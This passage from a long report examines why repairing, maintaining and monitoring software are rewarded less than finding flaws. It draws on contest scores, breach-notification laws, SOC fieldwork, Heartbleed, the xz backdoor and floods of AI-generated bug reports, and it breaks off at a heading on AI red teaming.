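| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 392.8 | 1st |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 219.4 | 4th |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 210.7 | 3rd |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 153.7 | 5th |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 135.9 | 6th |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 105.0 | 2nd |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 9.6 | 7th |

The seven teams together earned 44% more points for repairing flaws than for finding them. Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. 42-b3yond-6ug was second best at finding flaws but came sixth, because a bug in its system lost it most of its repair points. If only finding had counted, 42-b3yond-6ug would have won $3 million and Trail of Bits would have won nothing. Without the penalty for wrong answers, Theori would have finished second and won twice as much.

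The recalculation is a little unfair, since the teams would have built different systems under different rules. But that is also evidence that rules matter. Team Atlanta built eight separate repair agents, and Shellphish's system attacked each program it had repaired for five minutes before submitting the fix. At Pwn2Own they would have had no reason to do either. (Zhang and several co-authors come from Team Atlanta. The organisers supplied the scores.)

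DARPA reported in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) that the competing systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18 of these, 11 of them repaired, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, 12 of them repaired.

Judging the repairs was slow. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two general-purpose repair agents from 2025. Of the repairs that passed every automatic test, experts found that 38% from one agent and 46% from the other were wrong. One repair stopped an image program from crashing but made it draw the wrong colours at the edges. Checking each agent's repairs took one person about a week. The contest's organisers also had to check repairs by hand after the final, according to *PatchIsland* (2026). An audience at Black Hat can't do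 that during a talk, which may be why so few contests reward repair.

DARPA announced the winners on DEF CON's main stage, so for once repair was at the centre of a hacker conference. DARPA honoured the teams for a research achievement, automating repair, and the people who maintain those programs by hand were still not on stage.

### Have the stages changed?

Black Hat has added tracks for defence, much as McGraw wanted, and DEF CON has had a volunteer-run Blue Team Village for defenders since 2018. But nobody seems to have published a count of attack and defence talks at either conference, so any claim about a trend there is an impression. The nearest figure is for USENIX Security. *Opening Remarks and Awards* (Balzarotti and Xu, 2024) lists "security analysis" as the most common topic among accepted papers, with 243 of 417. That category can include studies of both defences and attacks,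 so the figure doesn't show which was more common.

The Pwnie Awards at DEF CON, which hackers treat as their Oscars, are still almost entirely about attack. Every research prize described in *Pwnie Awards 2025* (Grunwald, 2025) went to people who had found a flaw or built an exploit, in categories such as "Best Crypto Bug". People who fix software appear mainly in the mock category for the lamest response from a vendor. Linux's developers won it in 2025 over their handling of a flaw. Microsoft won it in 2026 for threatening researchers with legal action, according to This Week in Security's *Microsoft wins 'lamest vendor' at Pwnie Awards 2026* (2026). Microsoft's award looks deserved, but there is no award for a maintainer who responds quickly and well.

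Professional bodies do honour people who build defences. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Past IEEE Cybersecurity Awards for Practice* lists two awards from 2025, one to the founders of Let's Encrypt, which made encryption certificates widely available to websites, and one to Steve Lipner for his work on secure software development. Window Snyder, whom Microsoft had hired from the hacker world, won in 2024, partly for work on how companies build secure software. Engineers and academics respect these awards, but they recognise whole careers or very large projects, so they offer little to someone early in a defensive job.

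A newer contest is open to people without such a record. In August 2026, SANS Institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026) announced the results of a competition for AI agents that investigate break-ins. Ninety professional investigators ran 1,775 tests on 123 entries and attacked each entry's safeguards before choosing the winners.

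## What did laws, audits and liability change inside companies?

Laws and industry rules put pressure on companies, whereas credit, bounties and prizes reward individuals, most of whom don't work for the company they help to protect. The rules can force a company to disclose its security failures, appoint a security chief or pay for a test, or they can make neglect expensive. They have given security chiefs more authority and probably larger budgets, but there is very little evidence on whether they raised the prestige of defensive work.

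### Microsoft changed course without a law

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates sent Microsoft's employees a memo, printed in full by The Register, that made security the company's highest priority. When Microsoft had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security". According to a USENIX lecture slide, *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, 7,000 programmers were to stop development that February for security training.

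No breach law prompted this, since California didn't pass the first one in the United States until that September. A Microsoft spokesman told Reuters at the time that the memo was not a response to any particular attack, according to CRN's *Gates Calls For New Focus On Security* (2002). But Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) traces it to a series of attacks that included the Code Red and Nimda worms. The later account is more believable, because few companies like to admit that attacks changed their strategy. Customers also had alternatives, and in September 2001 the research firm Gartner had advised companies hit by both worms to consider replacing Microsoft's web server.

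People inside Microsoft mattered too. In the company's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the security engineer Michael Howard recalls explaining vulnerabilities to Gates in a two-hour meeting in December 2001. He gave Gates a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, which he had co-written, and Gates emailed the following Monday to say he had read and loved it. In *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, Cherry (2002) counted the Trustworthy Computing initiative as Microsoft's third on security in a year, but gave it a better chance of success than the others because it came from the top of the company.

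So damaging attacks and worried customers can push even a dominant company to change. But worms are hard to miss, because they disrupt their victims' machines, and the victims know whose software let the worm in. A thief who copies a customer database leaves the original in place, and the customers may never find out. They can't punish a company for a breach they don't know about, so a law could make the most difference in these cases.

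### California made companies admit to breaches

California's breach notification law took effect in July 2003. *Section 1798.82* (2011) of the California Civil Code requires a business that holds personal data to "disclose any breach of the security of the system" to affected Californians. The duty covers only unencrypted data, which gave companies a reason to encrypt. If they lost an encrypted laptop, they didn't have to notify every customer whose data was on it.

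The California Legislature stressed in the findings of its breach notification bill that victims of identity theft have to act quickly. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced the bill, also hoped it would push companies to improve their security. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint at first told only Californians that criminals had obtained their records, then told people elsewhere after an outcry. By the end of 2009, 45 states had notification laws.

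The Samuelson Clinic at Berkeley's law school interviewed seven security chiefs about breach-notification laws in 2007. In the extract quoted in Schneier's *Security-Breach Notification Laws* (2007), they said the duty to notify had "empowered" them to introduce access controls, auditing and encryption. Some sent their staff news of breaches elsewhere and the lessons to draw from them. Some organisations had a "that could have been us" moment and fixed the same flaws in their own systems.

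Pat Cahalan, a reader of Schneier's blog, explained why this helped. Managers may ignore a warning that their practices are insecure, but they listen when they hear that a company in the news had the same practices. Defenders can point to a disaster at a competitor, which partly solves the problem that nobody sees the disasters they prevent.

Seven interviews is a very small sample, and security chiefs have an obvious reason to like a law that gives them more influence. Their account is still useful because it describes how the law worked inside companies, which larger studies can't show.

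### Did the laws make anyone safer?

Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, came closest to measuring defensive work itself. He collected monthly records of the web server software versions that 213,810 American companies were running. Older versions contain known vulnerabilities, so the software's age roughly measures how promptly a company installs updates. He then compared California-based companies with those elsewhere, before and after the law.

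California's companies ended up with software that was 1.8–2.8% newer, a difference of about ten days in one estimate. Murciano-Goroff calls the effect modest, though ten days can matter a great deal when attackers start using a flaw within hours, as they did with React2Shell. The estimates may understate what the law achieved, since companies elsewhere also had Californian customers to notify, and web servers don't reveal whether a company has encrypted its data.

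Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, studied identity theft, the harm the laws were meant to prevent. They used reports to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 50 states for each half-year from 2002 to 2009, a total of 800 observations. They could compare the change in a state that had just adopted a law with the change over the same period in states that hadn't, because states adopted their laws at different times. They also adjusted for income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud.

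This comparison would be misleading if states had passed laws because identity theft was rising there. Romanosky and colleagues found no sign of this in an earlier version of the paper. Simitian said California's law passed partly because of "a spelling error, an afterthought", which also suggests that the timing depended a lot on chance.

"Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?" estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1%. An earlier version put the figure at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. The paper describes the 6.1% as a reduction in theft caused by breaches, but its data covered identity theft from every source. If breaches caused 35% of identity theft, the highest share the paper cites, theft from breaches would have to fall by about 17% (6.1 ÷ 35) to reduce the total by 6.1%.

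That would be a large effect for the letters alone. After the ChoicePoint breach, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring. Either companies improved their security considerably, which the web server data doesn't suggest, or the true effect is near the bottom of the range. Stricter laws also didn't reduce theft any more than weaker ones did, which is another reason for caution.

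Studies that count breaches have reached different results. Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, found significantly fewer breaches after notification laws took effect, while *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) found no decrease and describes its null results as precise. Romanosky and colleagues had avoided counting breaches because a notification law makes companies report breaches they would once have hidden. The count can therefore rise while security improves.

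The design of a breach notification law may matter more than its existence. Kesari (2024) found that requiring companies to tell customers about a breach had little effect on reports of identity theft, but that also requiring them to tell a state regulator, who can ask difficult questions and follow up, cut reports by about 10%. Laws that required notices even for low-risk breaches increased reports by 4%, perhaps because customers who get too many notices stop reading them.

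### A security chief and a yearly test

A notification law leaves companies to decide how to avoid the next breach, but other rules specify what they must do. New York's financial regulator adopted one such rule in 2017 for the banks, insurers and other financial companies it supervises. *Section 500.4* of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations requires each company to designate a chief information security officer (CISO), who must report in writing to the board or its equivalent at least once a year.

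The New York Department of Financial Services' *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023) defines the chief information security officer (CISO) as a qualified person who oversees the security programme and enforces the policy. Since 2024, the CISO and the company's highest-ranking executive have both had to sign its yearly statement on compliance. That guarantees defenders a hearing from people who might otherwise learn of the security team only after a disaster. But the CISO can work for an outside contractor, so a small company may comply without hiring anyone.

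New York also requires a penetration test at least once a year, from both inside and outside the company's systems, according to NCC Group's *NYDFS NYCRR Part 500*. Securicentrix's *Regularly test security systems and processes in line with PCI DSS requirements* describes a similar requirement in the payment card industry's security standard, which also requires a test after any significant change. The card standard is a private rule, but it has much of the force of law for shops because their banks require them to follow it.

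These tests again mainly benefit people who are good at breaking in and finding flaws, by guaranteeing them work regardless of how much their employer cares about security.

### How a required test becomes a formality

A company that wants to know its weaknesses will look for the most thorough tester it can afford, while one that only wants a certificate will look for the cheapest and least troublesome. If a rule mostly brings in customers who only want a certificate, good testers have to compete with people selling little more than paperwork.

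Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested how badly certification can fail. They built an imitation online shop with 35 known security problems, 29 of which a remote scan was supposed to cover. They then bought automated scans from six services that certify shops under the card standard, at prices from $250 to $2,995 a year. All six certified the shop while it still had major vulnerabilities. None of the scanning companies approved by the card industry detected SQL injection, a well-known attack that can let a stranger read a site's database.

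Rahaman and colleagues then ran their own, gentler scanner on 1,203 real online shops and found that 86% had at least one problem that should have disqualified them. Large companies face stricter checks, including audits by outside assessors, but these checks can also fail. The retailer Target held a certificate of compliance when thieves took details of 40 million payment cards in 2013.

This is strong evidence that the cheapest permitted check had become a formality. It is weaker evidence about penetration tests, and it can't show how insecure the shops would have been without the standard. New York's definition makes a penetration test harder to replace with a scan, because the final text in Arnold & Porter's *Redline Comparison* (2017) requires assessors to "attempt to circumvent or defeat the security features" of a system.

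Even so, buyers often can't tell what they are getting, as in Akerlof's market for used cars, except that here a rule obliges them to buy. For *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, Knowles, Baron and McGarr interviewed 54 people who sold, bought or oversaw security tests, mainly in Britain. They concluded that clients were receiving "ambiguous and inconsistent services". What one firm called a penetration test, another might call a vulnerability scan with some manual checking. Most of the problems arose in agreeing what to test and in reporting the results, so they recommended standards for those stages and not for the testing itself. In Lancaster University's *Ethical hacking industry needs greater professional standards report highlight*, Knowles blames the uneven quality on confused buyers combined with growing demand for assurance "in order to do business".

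Publishing audit results might not help. John W., an auditor who commented on Schneier's post, supported publishing breaches but not audit findings. He had several times seen organisations that had to publish their audits hire reviewers who were incompetent, or who knew that the client would rehire them only if they found nothing wrong. He preferred to let companies keep the findings private unless the same problem recurred. This is one person's experience, but it matches Anderson's account of product makers shopping around for lenient evaluators.

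### How much does neglect cost?

If nobody reacts to a breach, a company loses little by admitting to it. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) examined a retailer that had suffered a breach and found no evidence that customers spent less because of it. The owner of the retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million for a breach involving 47 million customer records, or less than $4 a record. Its quarterly profit was up 47% a year later.

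In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules that gave listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident after judging that it mattered to investors. Companies also had to describe in their annual reports how the board oversaw cyber risk and what relevant expertise the responsible managers had. But a research review cited in *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) found that a breach typically lowers the share price by only about 0.3%, and not for long. For a company worth $10 billion that is $30 million, which would pay for a lot of security staff, but managers can reasonably expect the price to recover.

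The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act places more direct demands on manufacturers. It covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are already using, through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (described in its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*). An early warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to ITcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix becomes available.

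The reporting duty applies even to old products that the manufacturer no longer supports, but only once the manufacturer knows about a problem. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) points out that manufacturers don't have to search their old products for problems. A company might therefore prefer not to watch for attacks on them.

Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to show that new products meet security requirements before selling them, and provide security updates throughout a stated support period. Fines for serious violations can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €250 million.

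The Act is unusual among these rules because it requires companies to fix their products as well as to test them or disclose problems. An engineer who wants a month to fix old code will be able to tell managers that the law requires the repair. Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) says the reporting duties alone may increase the pressure to fix flaws. Those duties began less than three months ago, so it is too early to know whether they have had that effect.

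### When the security chief is the one in court

Regulators can also hold individuals responsible, and many security chiefs think this makes their job less attractive. Two cases especially alarmed them.

In 2016 two hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. The company's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay them $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty programme and had them sign agreements that falsely claimed they had taken no data. The FTC was investigating Uber's security at the time, and Sullivan didn't tell it about the theft. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

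SolarWinds makes software for managing networks, and hackers linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in its updates. In 2023 the SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown. It accused them of misleading investors by publicly praising SolarWinds' security while staff privately described serious weaknesses. A judge threw out most of the case in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

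Neither Sullivan nor Brown was charged simply for failing to stop an attack. Sullivan hid one, and the SEC accused Brown of making false statements. So an honest security chief has less to fear than the headlines made it seem, though years of litigation are punishing even for someone who wins. In the SolarWinds case, the SEC also used employees' candid internal messages as evidence. Some defenders may now hesitate to write down what is wrong with a system, even though they need to do so to get it fixed.

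The threat of liability can also improve the job. Security Magazine's *36% of organizations have outlined roles within cybersecurity teams* (2025) reports a survey by the internet company Fastly, in which 93% of organisations had changed their policies in the previous year over concerns about CISOs' personal liability, and 41% had given the CISO a larger part in strategic decisions at board level. However, Socket's *Survey Finds Over Half of CISOs Manage 10 Security Areas* reports that more than half of CISOs at private companies lacked key protections against lawsuits, such as directors' insurance or a strong promise that the company would cover their costs.

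These surveys don't show whether good candidates now avoid the job. A study could check by comparing turnover and unfilled posts at listed companies, which the SEC regulates, with those at similar private companies, before and after the SEC sued Brown in October 2023.

### More jobs and authority, but how much more respect?

There is reasonably good evidence that rules increase spending and hiring. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* found that companies were more likely to increase investment in cybersecurity after notification laws were introduced. Kim and colleagues found that companies subject to these laws were more likely to appoint executives who specialised in IT.

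Bana and colleagues matched announced breaches with online job advertisements. After a breach, companies became two percentage points more likely to advertise security jobs, and the effect was strongest three months after the announcement. But they also became about two points more likely to advertise for lawyers and public relations staff. Advertising shifted towards security jobs when a breach attracted a lot of news coverage and online searches, which most breaches don't. The security jobs were mostly in detecting and analysing threats rather than prevention, so publicity seems to have increased monitoring more than protection.

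None of these studies measured what colleagues thought of the people who filled the jobs. A company may hire a security analyst because it respects the work, or because it has just had to notify customers of a data breach. The security chiefs who told the Samuelson Clinic that they felt empowered offer better evidence of respect, but other departments may obey someone who can delay a product launch and still consider that person a nuisance.

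Most of the new authority also belongs to one person in each company. New York's rule gives the CISO access to the board, but not the analyst who investigates alarms at night. Even the CISO's position with the board seems insecure. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Beyond the firewall* (2026), the chief executive of the security firm ISTARI was still urging companies to move cyber risk "from the boiler room to the boardroom", 23 years after California's law took effect.

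## Why are fixing, maintaining and monitoring still rewarded less than finding flaws?

Analysts who watch for attacks have gained little from the rules that gave security chiefs more authority. They do have steady jobs and decent salaries, but many people who maintain free software have neither. Both groups have little to show for their work when it goes well. Since 2025, AI has also made it much easier to send maintainers reports of real and imaginary flaws.

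### Monitoring is duller than it looks

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. When a tool raises an alarm, an analyst decides whether it matters, then deals with it or passes it to a more senior colleague. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that 79% of these centres operate 24 hours a day and that the most common size is two to ten people. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs, so a team of five has almost nobody to spare.

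For *Humans Are Dynamic — Our Tools Should Be Too* (2017), Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues had an anthropologist train five computer science students in fieldwork, then studied security analysts' work by having the students take jobs as analysts. Over four years, the project covered five security operations centres, two at universities and three at companies. The researchers had expected urgent investigations and clever teamwork, but within a few weeks they had found mostly boredom. The first student spent two or three hours a day searching 70 gigabytes of log data to work out when and where each alarm had started. He handled at least 15 alarms a day, and each took about ten minutes.

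Monitoring is rewarded less partly because nobody sees the attacks a monitoring centre prevents. Its managers still have to justify its budget, so they count things such as closed tickets. An analyst who spends an afternoon on one suspicious alarm may catch an intruder, but will close fewer tickets than a colleague who follows the manual. Counting tickets therefore discourages this kind of investigation, which is the most valuable part of monitoring.

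In *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (2015), Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues traced burnout to vicious cycles they found during six months of fieldwork in one company's security operations centre. In one cycle, managers don't give inexperienced analysts access to sensitive systems, so the analysts can only follow set procedures. They learn little, and managers never get a reason to trust them with more. This explains why a job that sounds exciting can wear people out. The model also fitted field notes from a university's centre, though that is a small test.

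The fieldworkers broke one such cycle by writing a simple tool that gathered the basic facts about each alarm, which cut that work from ten minutes to ten seconds. When the manager saw how easy it had become, he told the compliance analyst, who wasn't comfortable with technical work, to handle malware alarms as well. The fieldworkers had to redesign the tool before the analyst could use it.

*Before the Vicious Cycle Starts* (Thimmaraju, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 71% of analysts reported burnout and 64% were considering leaving their jobs within a year. The survey came from Tines, which sells automation to these teams and so benefits from bad news about manual work. Analysts who consider leaving also may not do so, and Crowley found that staff most commonly stay for three to five years. The paper also cites a smaller study, of 35 people who respond to attacks,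 that is more relevant to prestige. It identified inadequate recognition as one cause of burnout, alongside workload, changing priorities and unclear goals.

### Watching pays less than breaking in, but building pays more

Cybersecurity Guide reproduces average US salaries from CyberSeek, a database of security jobs.

| Job | Career level | Average salary |
|---|---|---|
| Incident and intrusion analyst | Entry | $101,130 |
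| Cybersecurity analyst | Middle | $115,795 |
| Penetration and vulnerability tester | Middle | $132,457 |
| Cybersecurity engineer | Advanced | $143,992 |

The tester earns 31% more than the incident analyst, but much of that reflects seniority. At the same level, the gap is 14%. Engineers, who build defences, earn more than either, though they are also more senior. IANS's *Cybersecurity Staff Compensation, 2023–2024* (2024) also reports higher pay for engineers, with average total pay of $156,000 for an engineer who works on security architecture and $108,000 for an analyst in security operations. So defence as a whole doesn't pay badly, and the lower pay is mostly for monitoring.

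Whether low standing drives people out of these jobs is less clear. In IANS's *The 2026 Cybersecurity Talent Crisis Is Already Here* (2026), a survey of 515 security professionals, only 34% planned to stay with their employer for the next year. But ordinary staff were slightly more likely to plan on staying (37%) than senior leaders (33%). If people were mainly leaving the lowest-status work, one would expect staff to be less likely to stay.

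The same survey found that job satisfaction had little or no correlation with pay and a fairly strong one (0.63) with career progression. In the earlier IANS survey, feeling valued and having a chance to advance were most closely related to whether people were thinking of changing jobs. In a SANS (2026) survey of operations centres, meaningful work was the main reason people stayed, and pay came fourth.

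These results suggest that employers could keep more analysts by giving them interesting investigations and a route to promotion. Many employers seem to think they already do enough. In the SANS survey, 59% of security leaders said management paid close attention to hiring and keeping staff, but only 32% of practitioners agreed. Help Net Security's *The SOC's visibility gap comes down to staffing* reports that this gap has appeared every year SANS has asked the question.

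Monitoring can also carry prestige. Threat hunters, for example, are at the top of SANS's lists of the coolest jobs. They often work in the same centres as junior analysts, but they choose what to investigate, while junior analysts mostly work through a queue of false alarms.

### Heartbleed, xz and the people who kept them running

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. It has a feature that lets one computer send another a short message and ask for it back, to check that the connection still works. The sender also states how long the message is, and until April 2014 OpenSSL didn't check that this was true. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and get back whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. This vulnerability, called Heartbleed, affected roughly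 half a million websites.

Steve Marquess, who managed OpenSSL's money, wrote after Heartbleed that the project typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. Only one person, Stephen Henson, worked on it full time, and Marquess thought it needed at least half a dozen. OpenSSL also earned money from contracts, but that money paid for work the clients wanted. Neel Mehta, a Google engineer who was one of Heartbleed's discoverers, received $15,000 from the Internet Bug Bounty, more than OpenSSL typically received in seven years of donations, and gave it away.

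In response to Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation persuaded about a dozen technology companies to pledge $100,000 a year each for three years to neglected projects. The money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. In a 2020 study of OpenSSL, James Walden found that the project's activity, code quality and working practices had changed markedly after Heartbleed. He also concluded that counting a project's known vulnerabilities is a poor way to judge its security. A library can have no known vulnerabilities simply because nobody has examined it.

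Ten years later, an attacker exploited the same weakness. Lasse Collin maintained xz, a free file-compression tool included in most Linux systems, alone and in his spare time. In 2022 several apparent strangers complained on the project's mailing list that he was too slow and pressed him to let somebody else take over. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and reminded them that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". A helpful contributor who used the name Jia Tan became a co-maintainer. In early 2024, Jia Tan released versions of xz with a backdoor that could have let the attacker run commands on many Linux servers.

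Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed the backdoor in March 2024, before most systems had installed it. He had noticed remote logins taking half a second longer than they should while he was testing a database's performance. Engineers rightly admired him for this. But the plan got that far because Jia Tan gave an exhausted volunteer regular help, which few other people had offered him.

These two cases are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often neglected projects lead to disaster. More money wouldn't necessarily have prevented either. A second developer had reviewed the code that caused Heartbleed and missed the error. Still, a maintainer with a salary and colleagues would have been much harder to pressure than Collin was.

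### Three times the work for each real flaw

Someone also has to read the reports that bug hunters send in. Researchers, too, have paid less attention to this work than to bug hunting. Plantin and Hurel's 2025 study of people who manage bug bounties draws on 13 interviews, while Akgul and colleagues surveyed far more people about hunting.

The curl project shows how burdensome triage can be. Its bounty program began in 2019 and had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws by the time it ended. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability. From 2025 the share was below 5%, largely because people were asking language models to find flaws and forwarding whatever the models produced.

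In a 2025 post called *Death by a thousand slops*, Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote that each report occupied three or four members of the security team for between half an hour and three hours each. At the low end, three people spend half an hour each on a report. If 15% of reports are real, the team reads about seven reports and spends about 10 person-hours for each real flaw. If 5% are real, it reads 20 reports and spends 30 person-hours, three times as much work, before it starts on a fix.

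Stenberg told the Swedish site etn.se that the project had to slow the flood "in order not to drown". The site's *cURL removes bug bounties* reports that curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 to remove one incentive for sending in nonsense. Joshua Rogers, well known for finding real flaws with AI, thought this was a great idea. Public credit had helped attract people to bug hunting, but curl now also tried to deter them with public shame, threatening to "ban you and ridicule you in public", according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

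Projects that stop paying for reports still have to handle them. When curl ended its bounty, it moved reports to GitHub, but within a month it announced that the move had been a mistake and that reports would return to HackerOne in March, still without rewards (curl, 2026). Nextcloud, which makes software for storing and sharing files, also suspended payments because of illegitimate AI reports. It still names people who report valid flaws, but it now accepts AI-assisted reports only if the sender has checked them by hand and can prove it with screenshots, according to heise online's *Due to AI*.

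The effort required to find a bug used to limit the number of reports. When a hunter had to search for 20 hours, a bad report wasted mostly the hunter's time. With a language model, the sender can spend a minute on a report and leave the maintainers to check it. Suspending a bounty because of this spam also takes income from honest hunters.

### Filters don't help with real flaws

Google first tried to filter out the bad reports. Since 2022, it had offered $100 to $31,337 for flaws found in its own open-source software. In March 2026, it complained that some reports contained made-up ways to trigger a flaw, while others described real mistakes in code that no attacker could reach. CSO Online (2026) reports that Google began to require stronger proof for some rewards, such as a test that reproduces the fault or a repair that the project has already accepted. A finder who submits a repair does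 some of the work of fixing the flaw.

This wasn't enough, and *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in these products on 1 October. Google said that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. It still accepts supply-chain reports, which cover ways an attacker could tamper with the code before it reaches users. According to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026), Google plans to redesign the programme and give an update in early 2027. Meanwhile, it has suggested that researchers try its other bounties or its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements.

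Valid reports add to the problem too, because AI now finds many real flaws. Even at curl, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. Results vary between projects, however. In May 2026 he wrote that of a new Anthropic model's findings on curl, only one was a confirmed vulnerability. Curl's developers and outside researchers had been checking its code intensively for years, so a neglected library would probably have more vulnerabilities left to find.

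Others have more real flaws than they can handle. The developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, said in October that Google was "completely overwhelmed" by flaws that AI models had found, both inside and outside the company. They warned that this was affecting how Google handles Android's security fixes and adapts them for older versions (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). GrapheneOS depends on those fixes but can't see Google's internal work, so "completely" may be an exaggeration. The complaint is still consistent with HackerOne's figures, which showed a growing number of valid reports waiting for a fix, and with Stanley's account of reports to large open-source projects.

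A maintainer can reject an invalid report and move on, but a valid one creates more work. Somebody has to reproduce the flaw, fix it without breaking anything, adapt the fix to every version still in use, and persuade people to install it. Better proof of the flaw speeds up only the first step. Because a responsible maintainer can't ignore valid reports, a flood of them is in some ways harder to deal with than a flood of invalid ones.

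Who controls the pace of reports also matters. Google's own agent, PageBreak, has found more than 500 flaws of one common type in the company's websites, and Google can slow it down if its engineers fall behind. A volunteer who maintains a software library can't slow down strangers using similar tools.

The Internet Bug Bounty, which had already cut its rewards, stopped accepting new submissions in March 2026. HackerOne, which runs it, said the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had "substantively shifted", according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The fund had given 80% of each award to the finder and 20% to the project that had to fix the flaw. That split was more generous to maintainers than most bounties, but it still reflected an assumption that finding was the hard part. The pause ended rewards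 at Node.js, a widely used system for running web applications, but its team kept checking reports.

### Who pays for patches?

Google (2013) started its Patch Rewards Program to pay for changes that would make important open-source software safer in general, beyond fixing one known flaw. Rewards initially ranged from $500 to $3,133.70, while Google paid up to $20,000 for a flaw in its own websites. To qualify, contributors had to get their changes accepted by the project's maintainers, who received nothing for reviewing them. From 2020, Google also offered some projects $5,000 or $30,000 in advance. Upfront payment suits maintenance better than a prize because volunteers can plan around it.

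A more recent scheme pays people to extend OSV-SCALIBR, Google's tool for finding vulnerable components in software. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, these additions have already helped the company find and deal with leaked secrets in its own systems. This is useful, but the scheme still pays for better ways to find problems.

Maintainers receive larger sums through funds. Google, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft and OpenAI have together provided $12.5 million to help open-source projects cope with AI-generated reports, according to daily.dev's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*. But Google alone paid finders a record $17.1 million in 2025, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (2026). The $12.5 million will also provide AI triage tools, which may save maintainers time but don't pay them for the work that remains.

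These comparisons leave out most spending on repair. Companies employ many developers who fix flaws as part of their jobs, and their salaries surely total far more than all bounties combined. It is unusual that companies pay finders publicly and for each discovery. Volunteers and people who want public credit do get less for fixing flaws than for finding them, but that doesn't mean companies value finding flaws more than fixing them.

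Outside rewards for repair have stayed small for several reasons. People who find flaws can sell them elsewhere, as Mozilla recognised when it started its bounty, but companies such as Google don't have to compete with criminals to buy patches. Repairs are also harder to judge than exploits, as DARPA's AI contest showed. When a library is free, every company that uses it benefits from a repair no matter who pays, so each has a reason to wait for the others. OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year, even though its users included some of the richest companies in the world.

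Paying by the patch could go wrong in the same way as paying by the report. A language model can produce a plausible patch about as easily as a plausible report, and a maintainer has to read the patch even more carefully, because accepting a bad one changes the program. Jia Tan earned the trust that made the xz backdoor possible by first submitting useful patches. Paying experienced maintainers a salary to review other people's work would probably be better, but someone would have to commit money for years without knowing which disasters it will prevent.

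AI may eventually improve the bargaining position of people who repair software, because flaws are becoming easy to find while careful review is still scarce. Google has cut some rewards for Chrome flaws but raised rewards for Android flaws, and it expected to pay bug hunters more in total in 2026 than in its record year.

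## Do evaluation, red teaming and oversight research on AI have low standing?

Most people who test and supervise AI systems have higher standing than OpenSSL's maintainers or the analysts who watch for alarms at night. Some evaluators are among the best-known people in AI, thousands of people apply to train in safety research, and conferences accept more of this research every year. But security researchers still publish more ways of attacking AI systems than of protecting them, and some kinds of testing bring little prestige.

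### Attack papers outnumber defence papers

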